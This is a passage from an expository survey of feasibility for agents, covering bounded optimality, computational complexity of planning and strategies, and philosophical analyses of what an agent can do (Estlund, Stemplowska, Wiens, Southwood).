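Bounded optimality depends on the probabilities the designer assigns to environments. In the sorting example, $r_2$ and $r_1 r_2$ have the same average value when the deadline can fall anywhere in the ten seconds. If it always falls at 3 seconds, $r_2$ scores 0 and $r_1 r_2$ scores 0.2. If it always falls at 6 seconds, $r_2$ scores 0.5 and $r_1 r_2$ still scores 0.2. A designer who assumes the wrong distribution may therefore choose a program that does badly on the letters that arrive.

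The worst-case version of asymptotic bounded optimality needs no probabilities, and worst-case regret gives learning theorists a similar option. But the designer still has to say which environments count, and these have to vary. If the only environment were one known safe, the definition would be trivial, because the best program would just contain the six digits of the combination and dial them.

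Even the best program a machine can run may be useless for the task. If every letter had to be sorted within one second, none of the three procedures would finish, and a program that does nothing would be bounded-optimal. The task is feasible only if the best program does as well as the task requires.

Russell and Subramanian leave open what happens when the agent learns. Its actions may then affect the situations it meets later, violating the assumption that each letter is a separate problem drawn from an unchanging distribution. If the program is too small to store everything useful, there may be no stable optimum, and the agent will have to keep rewriting itself.

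### Putting a price on deliberation

Ortega developed a different theory, in which deliberation has a price in information and the designer specifies no programs at all. Suppose an agent would choose option $x$ with probability $P_0(x)$ if it didn't deliberate, and chooses it with probability $P(x)$ after deliberating. The utility of the option is $U(x)$. The agent maximizes its expected utility minus a charge for the change from $P_0$ to $P$:

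$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the *relative entropy*, which is 0 if deliberation changes nothing and grows as the choice becomes more specific. The factor $\alpha$ converts units of information into units of utility, so a higher $\alpha$ makes deliberation more expensive. The best distribution is

$$P(x) = \frac{P_0(x)\, e^{U(x)/\alpha}}{\sum_y P_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\alpha}}$$

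Suppose a sorter has four bins and would choose among them at random if it didn't deliberate. The right bin has utility 1 and the others 0.

| Price $\alpha$ | Chance of the right bin | Cost of deliberation | Expected utility after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.30 |

As the penalty for processing information approaches zero, the agent becomes perfectly rational, and as the penalty grows, its choices approach the original random ones. The theory therefore describes a gradual loss of performance, whereas a function either belongs to $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$ or does not. An option the agent might choose without deliberating can become less likely but never strictly infeasible. One could still call a choice feasible if the information it requires stays within a set limit. Picking the right combination from a million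 equally likely ones, for example, takes about 20 bits.

For some ways of deliberating, information is a reasonable measure of effort. If an agent draws options at random from a very large set and keeps the best one, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit of relative entropy. But information doesn't measure the effort of solving the mathematical clue. An agent that at first thinks both doors are equally likely to be safe needs one bit to choose the safe one, whether the clue takes a second to solve or a century. Ortega acknowledged that nobody understood the formal relationship between probability distributions and computing time or memory, and linked the problem to deep open questions in complexity theory.

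## Does it matter how hard a plan is to find, describe and pay for?

Complexity theorists measure effort by how fast the number of computational steps grows with the size of the problem. In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately suggested a test of feasibility based on this growth, later called the *Cobham–Edmonds thesis*. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a function is feasibly computable if and only if some reasonable kind of machine can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than $n^k$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $k$ is fixed. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that meet this standard.

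Edmonds was studying how to form as many pairs as possible from a group in which only some pairs are acceptable. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) explains that mathematicians had a good theory of such matchings but no way to find one except brute force. With $V$ people and $E$ acceptable pairs, trying every subset of the pairs takes about $2^E$ steps, while Edmonds's algorithm takes about $V^2E$. The table gives the time each method needs at a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors.

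| People | Acceptable pairs | Edmonds's algorithm | Trying every subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 60 | 54 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 300 | 3 milliseconds | $6 \times 10^{73}$ years |

A machine 1,000 times faster would let brute force handle only ten more acceptable pairs in the same time.

### Why polynomial time?

One argument for the thesis is that P hardly depends on the machine. A Turing machine with several tapes can check whether a word of $n$ letters reads the same backwards in about $n$ steps, but a machine with one tape needs about $n^2$, so only the first would meet a limit of about $n$ steps. Turing machines can also simulate ordinary computers with at most a cubic increase in the number of steps. These differences can change the exponent of a polynomial running time, but the running time remains polynomial. By contrast, $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$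 can change whenever a new chip is introduced.

P is also closed under the ways programmers combine programs, so combining polynomial-time programs gives another polynomial-time program. If one program takes $n^2$ steps and runs a second program that takes $n^3$ steps at each of them, the total is $n^5$. If feasibility instead had a fixed limit such as $n^2$, two feasible programs could make an infeasible one. Ladha and colleagues note that the functions computable in polynomial time form the smallest class that contains every function computable in quadratic time and is closed under such combinations.

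The last argument is that, in practice, people usually have a polynomial algorithm for a problem when they can solve all the cases they care about. If the first such algorithm has a large exponent, later ones tend to have smaller exponents. The first polynomial method for factoring polynomials took about $n^8$ steps, and current methods take about $n^3$. Later algorithms for Edmonds's problem take about $\sqrt{V}\,E$ steps, which reduces the count for the largest group in the table from 3 million to 3,000.

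Ladha and colleagues report that neither Cobham nor Edmonds made the claim now named after them, that feasible computation must mean polynomial time. They also report that neither settled whether to measure feasibility by time, memory or both.

### Where the thesis fits badly

Under the thesis that an algorithm is feasible only if it runs in polynomial time, and that any polynomial-time algorithm is feasible, an algorithm that takes $n^{1000}$ steps counts as feasible, even though it needs about $10^{301}$ steps for an input of two symbols. An algorithm that takes $2^{0.000001n}$ steps counts as infeasible because it is exponential, even though it takes fewer steps than an $n^2$ algorithm for inputs of between two and about 51 million symbols.

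Ladha and colleagues reply that problems which really need enormous exponents are artificial, because theorists construct them only to be hard. A natural problem comes close, however. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and notes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A network of $n$ users has fewer than $n^{300}$ such groups, so brute force is a polynomial algorithm. It is still hopeless, since even 1,000 users form more than $10^{263}$ groups.

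If the size of the group is part of the input, the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. To check a proposed group of 300 friends, a program only has to look up 44,850 pairs. The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. As of December 2026, nobody knew whether such an algorithm exists, that is, whether P equals NP.

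Running times in complexity theory usually describe the worst case, which may never occur. SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) remark in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, although some practical formulas still take them exponential time.

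A change in the theory doesn't always change what anyone can solve, either. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published computer-checked proofs that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that even the version of SAT with at most three variables per clause takes exponential time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts all the satisfying assignments in less than exponential time. But according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, both companies' algorithms are purely theoretical and make no practical solver faster.

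An approximate answer may also be enough for an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. The exact problem is NP-complete, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm always finds a set at most twice as large as the smallest. Finally, the thesis may depend on physics, because a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer.

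### Less knowledge makes planning harder

A planning problem with $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ states. An agent that knows the starting state and the effect of every action can plan by keeping track of one state at a time, which takes only $n$ bits of memory, but an agent that knows less has to keep track of much more.

| What the agent knows | What the planner has to deal with | Complexity of deciding whether a plan exists |
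|---|---|---|
| The starting state and the effect of every action | One state at a time ($n$ bits) | PSPACE-complete |
| Every state as it arises, but not which outcome an action will have | A choice for each of up to $2^n$ states | EXP-complete |
| Only which states it might be in, with no sensing | A set of states at a time ($2^n$ bits) | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Partial observations | A choice for each of up to $2^{2^n}$ sets of states | 2EXP-complete |

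PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPSPACE is the class it can solve with exponential memory. EXP and 2EXP are the corresponding classes for exponential and doubly exponential time. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class. Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved the result for planning without sensing in 1999, and Jussi Rintanen proved the result for planning with partial observation in 2004.

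Ten facts give 1,024 states, but about $10^{308}$ sets of states. The agent that has to dunk a bomb in a possibly clogged toilet needs only one short plan, but a general program for finding such plans may have to search through these sets. Requiring the plan to be short makes the problem easier, so the conformant problem with a polynomial limit on plan length is only $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, so the last three problems in the table have no polynomial algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, so classical planning could still have one, though that would greatly surprise complexity theorists.

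Part of the difficulty comes from the short description. An input that lists every state is exponentially longer than a list of facts, so the same amount of work is smaller relative to the input's length. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites a proof that finding a policy for a fully observed Markov decision process described in this way is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time. But listing the states doesn't make the agent's task easier, because the list may be too long to write.

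### When no program can decide

Random outcomes also make a plan harder to find. Suppose an agent senses nothing, each of its two actions changes the state at random, and it wants a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with a probability above 90%. If it can take at most 20 actions, there are about 2 million sequences, and a program can calculate each one's chance of success. Without a limit, a program that tries longer and longer sequences will eventually find a good one if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

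Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. They adapted an older result about automata that change state at random. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* points out that this also holds for agents with partial observations, because an agent that observes nothing is a special case.

In the deterministic problems, a planner without sensors faces finitely many sets of states, but here it faces probability distributions over the states, and longer sequences of actions can keep producing new ones. The theorem shows that no program can recognize every case in which there is no excellent plan. It doesn't make any particular task impossible, and a search may still find an excellent plan quickly when there is one. If later rewards count for less, a planner can get as close as required to the best value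 by ignoring everything beyond a distant enough horizon.

### Finding, storing and following a plan

Finding, storing and following a plan are separate tasks, and any one of them may be the obstacle. The combination of a safe is hard to find but takes only six digits to write down and a few seconds to dial. A policy that reacts differently to every possible series of 40 yes-or-no observations may follow from a simple calculation, but writing it out in full takes about a trillion entries. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, fits in a few lines, but with 64 discs it takes about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ moves, or 585 billion years at one move per second.

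An agent that is given a plan only has to store and follow it, so it may carry out a plan that it could never have found. In the extreme case, no program could have found the plan. Ladha and colleagues discuss families of circuits in which each circuit handles inputs of one length. Some families of small circuits solve problems that no program can solve, because the definition does not require that a program be able to produce the circuits. Anyone who has one of these circuits needs few resources to store and run it. The Busy Beaver numbers raised the same difficulty, so Ladha and colleagues require a feasible computation to use one procedure for inputs of every length.

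An agent that doesn't trust the source of a plan also has to check it. Checking is fast for a problem in NP, but uncertain outcomes can make it hard. A sequence of 50 actions with two possible outcomes each can unfold in about $10^{15}$ ways. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) shows that evaluating such a sequence is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of the possible runs of a random computation end in "yes", and it contains all of NP. The difficulty lies in borderline cases, so an agent that needs only a rough estimate can simulate the plan 10,000 times and will usually be within one percentage point of the true chance of success.

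### Deciding whether an agent has a strategy

Partial observation similarly makes problems harder in the logics of strategic ability. Jamroga and Kurpiewski, in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, review how hard it is to decide whether agents have a strategy that guarantees a goal, when the input lists all the states of the game. The problem is P-complete if the agents see the whole state. If they have partial observations and no memory, it is $\Delta_2^P$-complete, which places it in the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given instant answers to questions in NP. Some versions are undecidable, for example when several agents with different views work together and remember everything they have seen.

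An agent that sees everything can build its strategy backwards from the goal, one state at a time. This fails for an agent that sees only part of its environment, because its choice in one state also fixes its choice in every state that looks the same to it. Most methods therefore try whole strategies in the worst case. An agent that can distinguish 30 situations and has three actions in each has about $2 \times 10^{14}$ strategies.

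Jamroga and Kurpiewski propose settling for a "pretty good" strategy. Their algorithm first finds a strategy that would win if the agent could see everything. Such a strategy may contain conflicts, which are pairs of states that look the same to the agent but are assigned different actions. The algorithm then looks for changes that remove conflicts without adding new possible outcomes, and it can return its current result at any time. In tests on models where few states looked alike, it found perfect strategies that other methods had missed.

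The algorithm sometimes returns a strategy that the agent cannot follow. At the two closed doors, it would start with "take door 1 if the treasure is there, and door 2 otherwise". This strategy has one conflict, which the algorithm cannot remove because taking the same door in both states would add the monster to the possible outcomes.

### Strategies short enough to use

Some definitions limit the strategy itself. Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano introduced *natural strategies* in 2017, on the grounds that people are bad at carrying out complicated plans and unlikely to think of them in the first place. A natural strategy is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last condition always holds. The size of the strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions. The formula

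$$\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle^{\le k} \varphi$$

means that the group $A$ has a natural strategy of size at most $k$ that guarantees $\varphi$.

Suppose a visitor has to find the way out of a building with 100 junctions, and two rules are enough: turn left at a red sign, and otherwise go straight. In a second building, the junctions have only numbers, and the visitor has to turn left at 40 of them in no particular pattern. The shortest list of rules for this building has about 40 symbols. A standard logic of ability treats the two plans alike, since each is a function that assigns an action to each of 100 junctions. If a plan can have at most $k = 10$ symbols, the visitor is able to leave the first building but not the second.

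The limit also makes it easier to decide what an agent can do. For any fixed $k$, the number of possible rule lists grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so a program can check them all. Limiting memory can have a similar effect. A goal is *limit-sure* reachable if some policies bring the chance of reaching it as close to 1 as desired. No algorithm can decide this for partially observed environments in general, but *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves that the problem is NP-complete for policies with only a small memory.

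The size of a natural strategy depends on the vocabulary of its conditions. The long list would shrink to two rules if someone put a sign at each of the 40 junctions, or gave the junctions a shared name that the visitor could recognize. The shorter list is reasonable with signs, because they make a building easier to leave. But the modeller chooses the vocabulary, and a convenient choice can make a difficult task look easy.

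### Strategies an agent can afford

Other logics give each agent a budget. Nils Bulling, Berndt Farwer, Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and others developed versions of alternating-time temporal logic in which every action has a cost. A typical formula,

$$\langle\langle A^b \rangle\rangle \varphi$$

means that the group $A$ has a strategy that guarantees $\varphi$ and never costs more than $b$.

For example, a passer-by who doesn't know the six-digit combination of a safe can try all the numbers in order. This policy succeeds whatever the combination is, but at ten seconds per attempt it can take up to ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The formula for "the safe is open" therefore holds with a budget of ten million seconds and fails with a budget of one hour. In an hour the passer-by can try 360 numbers, which gives a 0.036% chance of success, but the formula requires a guarantee. With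 a budget in the definition, whether the passer-by can open the safe depends on how much time they have.

Budgets are much harder to reason about if actions can replenish them, as when a robot recharges its battery. A budget then has no obvious upper limit, and for some logics that describe such budgets, no algorithm can always decide whether a formula holds.

### Could the agent have done otherwise?

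Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, apply budgets to responsibility. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that give the value of each variable from its causes. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable to a new value and recalculates the rest. But some of these changes are beyond anyone's control. In one of their examples, an alarm sounds, but the operator has too little time to abort a process, which then causes harm. Setting "the operator aborts" to true in the model removes the harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that the operator could have prevented it.

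Chakraborty and colleagues keep the equations but restrict the changes an agent can make. Each agent controls certain variables and can set each of them at most once. Setting a variable has a cost, and a condition called a gate determines whether the action is available, given what the agent observes and which resources remain. Resources may be consumable, like money, or exclusive, like a lock that two agents cannot hold at the same time. An outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent can bring it about through some sequence of available actions that its resources cover.

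Their worked example is a system that pauses only after $k$ of $n$ people approve. Suppose the system needs approval from three of five people and an attack is under way. In the unrestricted model, one can set "paused" to true directly, but no person controls that variable. Each person controls only their own approval, so nobody can stop the attack alone. Any three can stop it together if the window for approvals is still open and each has the resources to approve. Once the window has closed, even all five acting together cannot stop it.

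Chakraborty and colleagues show that, as common sense suggests, adding members to a group never makes an outcome infeasible, and neither does giving an agent more resources, provided that extra resources never close a gate. They also show that deciding whether a group can bring about an outcome within a given number of steps is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed sequence of actions step by step, given the resources left after each. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they turn a SAT formula into a model with one agent, who can set each variable to true or false. The goal is to make the formula true, which is feasible exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. All actions in this model are free and all gates are open, so the number of combinations makes the problem hard even without any shortage of resources.

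The definition lets the agent's observations open or close gates, but it doesn't require the agent to know which sequence of actions will work. Opening the safe therefore counts as feasible for a passer-by who is free to dial any number but doesn't know the combination, as it does under Dobrev's definition. A modeller can prevent this by adding a gate that allows only someone who has seen the number to dial it. But the modeller then has to specify the knowledge precondition by hand, which the definitions of Moore and Lespérance were meant to make unnecessary.

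### From hardness to infeasibility

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates their argument and objects to one of its assumptions.

Van Rooij and colleagues consider a learner that receives samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of situations and human behaviours. The learner must find a program of limited length that picks an appropriate behaviour more often than guessing would. The required advantage over guessing is small, and it may shrink as the size $n$ of the situation grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. They reason that if even this task is intractable, then so is learning to behave like a person.

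The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to decide which is true. An efficient learner would make this possible, because one could train it on the samples and test whether the result beats chance. But Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. So no efficient learner exists unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently.

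Guerzhoy objects that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning between the task description and the proof. In the description it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. A learner that works well on human behaviour might fail on the distributions in the proof, so its existence would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof shows only that no efficient learner succeeds on *every* such distribution, which theorists had essentially known since the 1980s.

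To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof uses no property of human behaviour, so it would equally show that no program can learn to classify these photographs, but programs learned to do this in 2012. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when that formula may have only two variables per clause, a case that programs solve quickly.

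One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy answers that people do such calculations with pen and paper, so learning may be easy if the data include the intermediate steps. If those steps are missing, the task is like predicting encrypted messages without the key, and failure at it is little evidence about whether a learner could learn to behave like a person. Practical learners also have built-in assumptions that suit some kinds of data, as the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet suited images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable.

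The dispute is about which class of environments the learner must handle. Van Rooij and colleagues need a result about one distribution, but their theorem requires a single learner to succeed on an enormous class of them. Narrowing the class to human behaviour alone would make the question trivial, because a "learner" could print a program that already contains the right answers. A useful theorem would need a class between these extremes, and somebody would first have to describe human behaviour mathematically to define it.

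Even a correct version of the theorem would limit only the search for a program. In one of the two cases in Perfect-vs-Chance, a short, efficient program predicts every answer. An agent given such a program could run it easily, however long it would have taken to learn it from samples.

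## Does feasibility depend on what would happen if the agent tried?

An agent may know what to do, have the time and resources to do it, and still not do it. *Feasibility* (Stemplowska, 2016) discusses a case from the philosopher David Estlund, in which nothing anyone could offer would induce a lecturer to dance like a chicken in front of the students. The chance that the lecturer will dance is close to zero, but the dance is easy, so most people would call it feasible. If they are right, feasibility can't simply be the probability that the agent will do something.

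The case matters in ethics and politics because many philosophers accept that people ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, call this principle "ought-implies-feasibility". If unwillingness made an action infeasible, the principle would let people escape any duty by being unwilling enough to fulfil it.

### Success if the agent tries

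The *conditional analysis* of ability sets the agent's willingness aside. An agent $A$ can do $X$ if and only if

$$\text{if } A \text{ tried to do } X,\; A \text{ would do } X$$

The lecturer can therefore dance like a chicken. But under this analysis, some lucky successes also count as abilities. Suppose the passer-by who doesn't know the safe's combination dials a number at random, and the safe opens. On the usual logic of "if", it was then true that the passer-by would open the safe if they tried, but few people would say they were able to open it.

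Brennan and Southwood replace "would" with a probability. As Stemplowska reports, they define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying":

$$P(A \text{ does } X \mid A \text{ tries to do } X) \ge t$$

Here $t$ is whatever probability counts as reasonable. With one attempt, the passer-by has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, so opening it is infeasible even if they get lucky. In an example from Brennan and Southwood, a father is too lazy to go to his daughter's hockey game. He is unlikely to go, but he would almost certainly get there if he set out, so going is feasible for him.

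In probability theory, the vertical bar in the formula means dividing the probability that $A$ tries and succeeds by the probability that $A$ tries. This ratio is undefined if $A$ is certain not to try. It can also be misleading when agents choose when to try. A climber who attempts a wall only in dry weather may succeed nine times out of ten, but would do worse in today's rain. The formula must therefore mean the chance of success $A$ would have in the present circumstances if $A$ tried.

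Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish two senses of "feasible", which Silva (2019) sets out and defends in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. An outcome is feasible in the *binary* sense if some agent has an action that would bring it about, given hard constraints such as logic and the laws of nature. It is more or less feasible in the *scalar* sense depending on how likely the action is to succeed, given soft constraints such as institutions, culture and other people's motivation, but not the agent's own. Opening the safe is feasible for the passer-by in the binary sense, because pressing the right six keys breaks no law of nature, but its scalar feasibility is only one in a million.

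Both senses depend on the time in question. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it fluently today but may be able to after studying it.

### What counts as trying

If "trying to open the safe" means dialing its combination, a passer-by who doesn't know the combination is certain to succeed, but if it means doing whatever one believes might work, the passer-by can only guess. Only the second reading matches the intuition that opening the safe is not feasible for the passer-by, and it makes feasibility depend on the agent's beliefs. The formal definitions of knowing how already include this dependence, because they require the agent to know which action comes next.

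Stemplowska argues that accounts of feasibility based on trying tacitly require the agent to know about the option. Suppose a prisoner could escape by pressing a certain stone, which opens a secret passage, but doesn't know this and would never think of touching the stone. Asking what would happen if the prisoner tried to escape through the passage means imagining a prisoner who already knows about it. Stemplowska concludes that the real prisoner can't feasibly escape.

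Groups raise a similar problem. Suppose the task is for everyone on Earth who can touch their nose to do so next Tuesday. Each person would almost certainly succeed if they tried, so the task seems highly feasible, more so than scoring a planned goal in football, which takes skill and luck. But nobody has told these billions of people about the plan, and no organization exists that could. The only difficult part is getting them all to try, and the conditional account leaves this out because it starts from the assumption that they do.

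### Agents who cannot try

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood describes Alarice, a concert pianist who easily plays the hardest pieces but never plays "Chopsticks". She associates it with something terrible that happened to her as a child, and is so averse to it that she can't even try to play it. If she somehow did try, she would easily succeed. So if feasibility depends only on what would happen if she tried, playing "Chopsticks" is feasible for her. Southwood thinks it isn't, because Alarice can't decide to play it.

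Those who disagree can question whether such people exist. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call trying "something that people can always do". Stemplowska replies that after long enough without sleep, a person may be unable even to will themselves to stay awake. Estlund accepts that some people can't motivate themselves to act, but denies that this makes them unable to act. On this view, Alarice can play "Chopsticks", though she can't get herself to do it.

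Another defence of the conditional analysis explains away the judgement that Alarice can't play the piece as a mistake. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this defence faces a dilemma. One version deals with people like Alarice, but exposes the analysis to obvious counterexamples, in which an agent can do something even though the "if" statement is false. The other avoids those counterexamples but doesn't solve the problem of people like Alarice.

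### Incentives as a test

Alarice and the lecturer are both certain not to act, so a definition that treats them differently has to say what distinguishes someone who can't try from someone who won't. Stemplowska proposes to test this with incentives. An action $X$ is feasible for $A$ if and only if there is an incentive such that, given the incentive,

- $A$ is likely to try to do $X$;
- $A$ is likely to do $X$;
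- $A$'s knowledge of how to do $X$ does not come from the offer itself.

The incentive only has to be conceivable, so immortality counts. Most people would dance like a chicken to live forever, so the dance is feasible for them. If Alarice wouldn't play "Chopsticks" even in exchange for immortality, playing it is infeasible for her.

The last clause deals with ignorance. Suppose the safe's combination is 482915. Offering the passer-by a million pounds to dial 482915 would get the safe open, but only because the offer reveals the combination. Offering a million pounds to open the safe doesn't reveal it, so a passer-by with one attempt would almost certainly still fail. With several months and no guard, the same offer might persuade the passer-by to try every number, and opening the safe would be feasible.

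Stemplowska answers the objection that conceivable incentives make too much feasible by distinguishing how costly an action is from how difficult it is. On this view, feasibility should depend only on difficulty, and an incentive changes only the cost. Kissing a frog is costly because it is disgusting, but it isn't difficult, whereas taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult even for someone who is happy to do it. Someone who can't normally approach a spider might do it if their child's happiness depended on it, and Stemplowska accepts that approaching the spider is then feasible for them in normal circumstances too.

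The test can also count too little as feasible. Some people would not commit murder for any reward, but this doesn't make them unable to. Stemplowska therefore adds that if $A$ sees $X$ as wrong, the test is whether a suitable incentive would exist if $A$ did not see it that way. This does not cover people whom no incentive would move for other reasons. A climber might want to reach the top of Everest more than anything else conceivable, so that no incentive would make her give up. Stemplowska accepts that giving up is infeasible for her, although she could easily turn back if she wanted to. Likewise, if the lecturer would refuse to dance even for immortality, and not on moral grounds, the test classes the dance as infeasible, which is the verdict Estlund meant his case to discredit.

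Southwood asks why the test should disregard a person's moral beliefs but not their emotions. Southwood suspects that one has to decide first which actions should count as open to the person, and then adjust the test to fit.

### What present resources allow

Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, treats feasibility as a restricted kind of possibility and doesn't define it in terms of trying. The model is a shopper with $100 to spend on three goods, priced at $5, $10 and $15. Buying five of each is infeasible because it would cost $150. Buying twenty of the $5 good is feasible, and so is buying ten of the $10 good, but not both.

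Wiens extends the budget to everything an agent can use to bring about an outcome, including technology, institutions, time and motivation. Agents can convert some of these resources into others, as when they spend money to motivate people, or invest them to have more later. A stock of resources is *attainable* if conversions and investments that are available now could produce it. The feasible set $F$ contains the possible worlds that have only attainable stocks, and in which resources produce outcomes only in ways consistent with how things actually work. Then

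$$X \text{ is feasible} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \exists w \in F:\; X \text{ holds in } w$$

One outcome is more feasible than another if it puts less strain on present resources.

In at least one world in $F$, the passer-by happens to dial the right number. In another, a blindfolded darts player hits the bullseye 100 times in a row. The account therefore counts both as feasible, which most people would reject. According to Southwood, Wiens later presented the account as giving only a necessary condition for feasibility. With that change, it does not have to exclude lucky successes, but it also does not define feasibility.

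Because motivation is one of the resources, the account can explain why Alarice can't feasibly play "Chopsticks", provided that nothing available now would overcome her aversion. But if nothing available would make the lecturer willing, the dance is infeasible too. Wiens argues that people often use "feasible" this way. In 2012, Nigeria's president said that an African free-trade regime was not feasible by 2017, and Wiens thinks it very plausible that a lack of political will was part of the reason. If we assessed feasibility by supposing that everyone tries, we would leave out that obstacle.

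Lawford-Smith makes the opposite choice so as not to let agents "off the moral hook". Wiens replies that we should establish what feasibility is before asking whether it limits people's duties.

The two sides also disagree about gambling cases. In roulette, a bet on black doubles the gambler's money with probability 0.474, and a bet on a dozen numbers triples it with probability 0.316. If feasibility is the chance of success given an attempt, doubling the money is more feasible than tripling it. Wiens finds the comparison odd because nothing the gambler does can influence the wheel. A defender of the definition can answer that the gambler at least chooses which risk to take. Wiens then removes that choice by imagining a single bet that pays double on black and triple on the dozen. Wiens doesn't regard this example as decisive and traces the dispute to a disagreement about whether feasibility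 is a matter of risk or of cost.

Silva objects that resources belong to particular agents, not to the world at large. A US senator can help a health bill pass by voting for it, whereas a campaigner has to spend time and money persuading senators. Similarly, the safe's owner has a resource the passer-by lacks, namely the combination. If we pool everyone's resources when we assess feasibility, we learn little about what the owner or the passer-by can do.

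### Holding different facts fixed

People who disagree about the lecturer may be holding different facts fixed. On a *multivocal* account, "feasible" has many senses, none of which is correct for all purposes. Each sense comes from a choice of present facts, $f$, to hold fixed. Given that choice, $X$ is feasible for $A$ if and only if, in some possible future consistent with $f$, $A$ competently and safely brings about $X$ through intentional action.

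The last two words are technical terms from the theory of knowledge. $A$ succeeds competently if enough of the success is due to $A$'s skill, and safely if $A$ could not easily have failed. They exclude different kinds of luck. If a hidden magnet pulls every dart into the bullseye, a player who hits it succeeds safely but not competently. When a good player makes a very hard shot that they hit about one time in eight, the success may be competent, but it isn't safe, because the player could easily have missed. Making the shot at least once in a long series of attempts can still be feasible.

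The dance is infeasible if we hold the lecturer's unwillingness fixed, but feasible if we allow it to change. The same is true of Alarice and her aversion. A passer-by who doesn't learn the combination and has one attempt can open the safe only by luck, so opening it is infeasible in this sense. It is feasible if the passer-by's ignorance may change, for example because the owner might reveal the combination.

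On this view, someone who calls a plan infeasible hasn't said anything definite unless the context makes clear what they are holding fixed. A party that wants a new voting system may be unable to get it through the present parliament but able to win support for it over 20 years. Both assessments can be true on this account, but it leaves open which one should determine what the party ought to do.

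### Worth deliberating about

Southwood accepts that people mean many things by "feasible" but argues that the word's central purpose is to settle what an agent can properly deliberate about. Deliberation here means deciding by weighing considerations, so tossing a coin doesn't count. Southwood distinguishes feasibility from the reasons that an agent weighs. For someone recovering from a surfing accident, enjoying the sport is a reason to take it up again and the danger is a reason not to. The fact that surfing again is feasible makes it one of the options but is not a further reason to do it.

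Southwood therefore proposes that $X$ is feasible for $A$ if and only if $X$ is a fitting object of $A$'s deliberation. Deliberation aims to determine what one will do by deciding what to do. It can't achieve this aim if the agent can't bring about the action at all, can't decide on it, or can't make success depend reliably enough on the decision.

The last condition excludes the 100 blindfolded bullseyes. Even if a player did hit them all, the decision to do so would have failed in nearly every other possible case, so people can do things that were never feasible for them. Alarice fails the condition about deciding, while the lecturer passes if merely unwilling. Southwood's example of unwillingness is someone who will almost certainly never read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a reliable friend has called such books dull. Reading them is still feasible, since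 the person could decide to.

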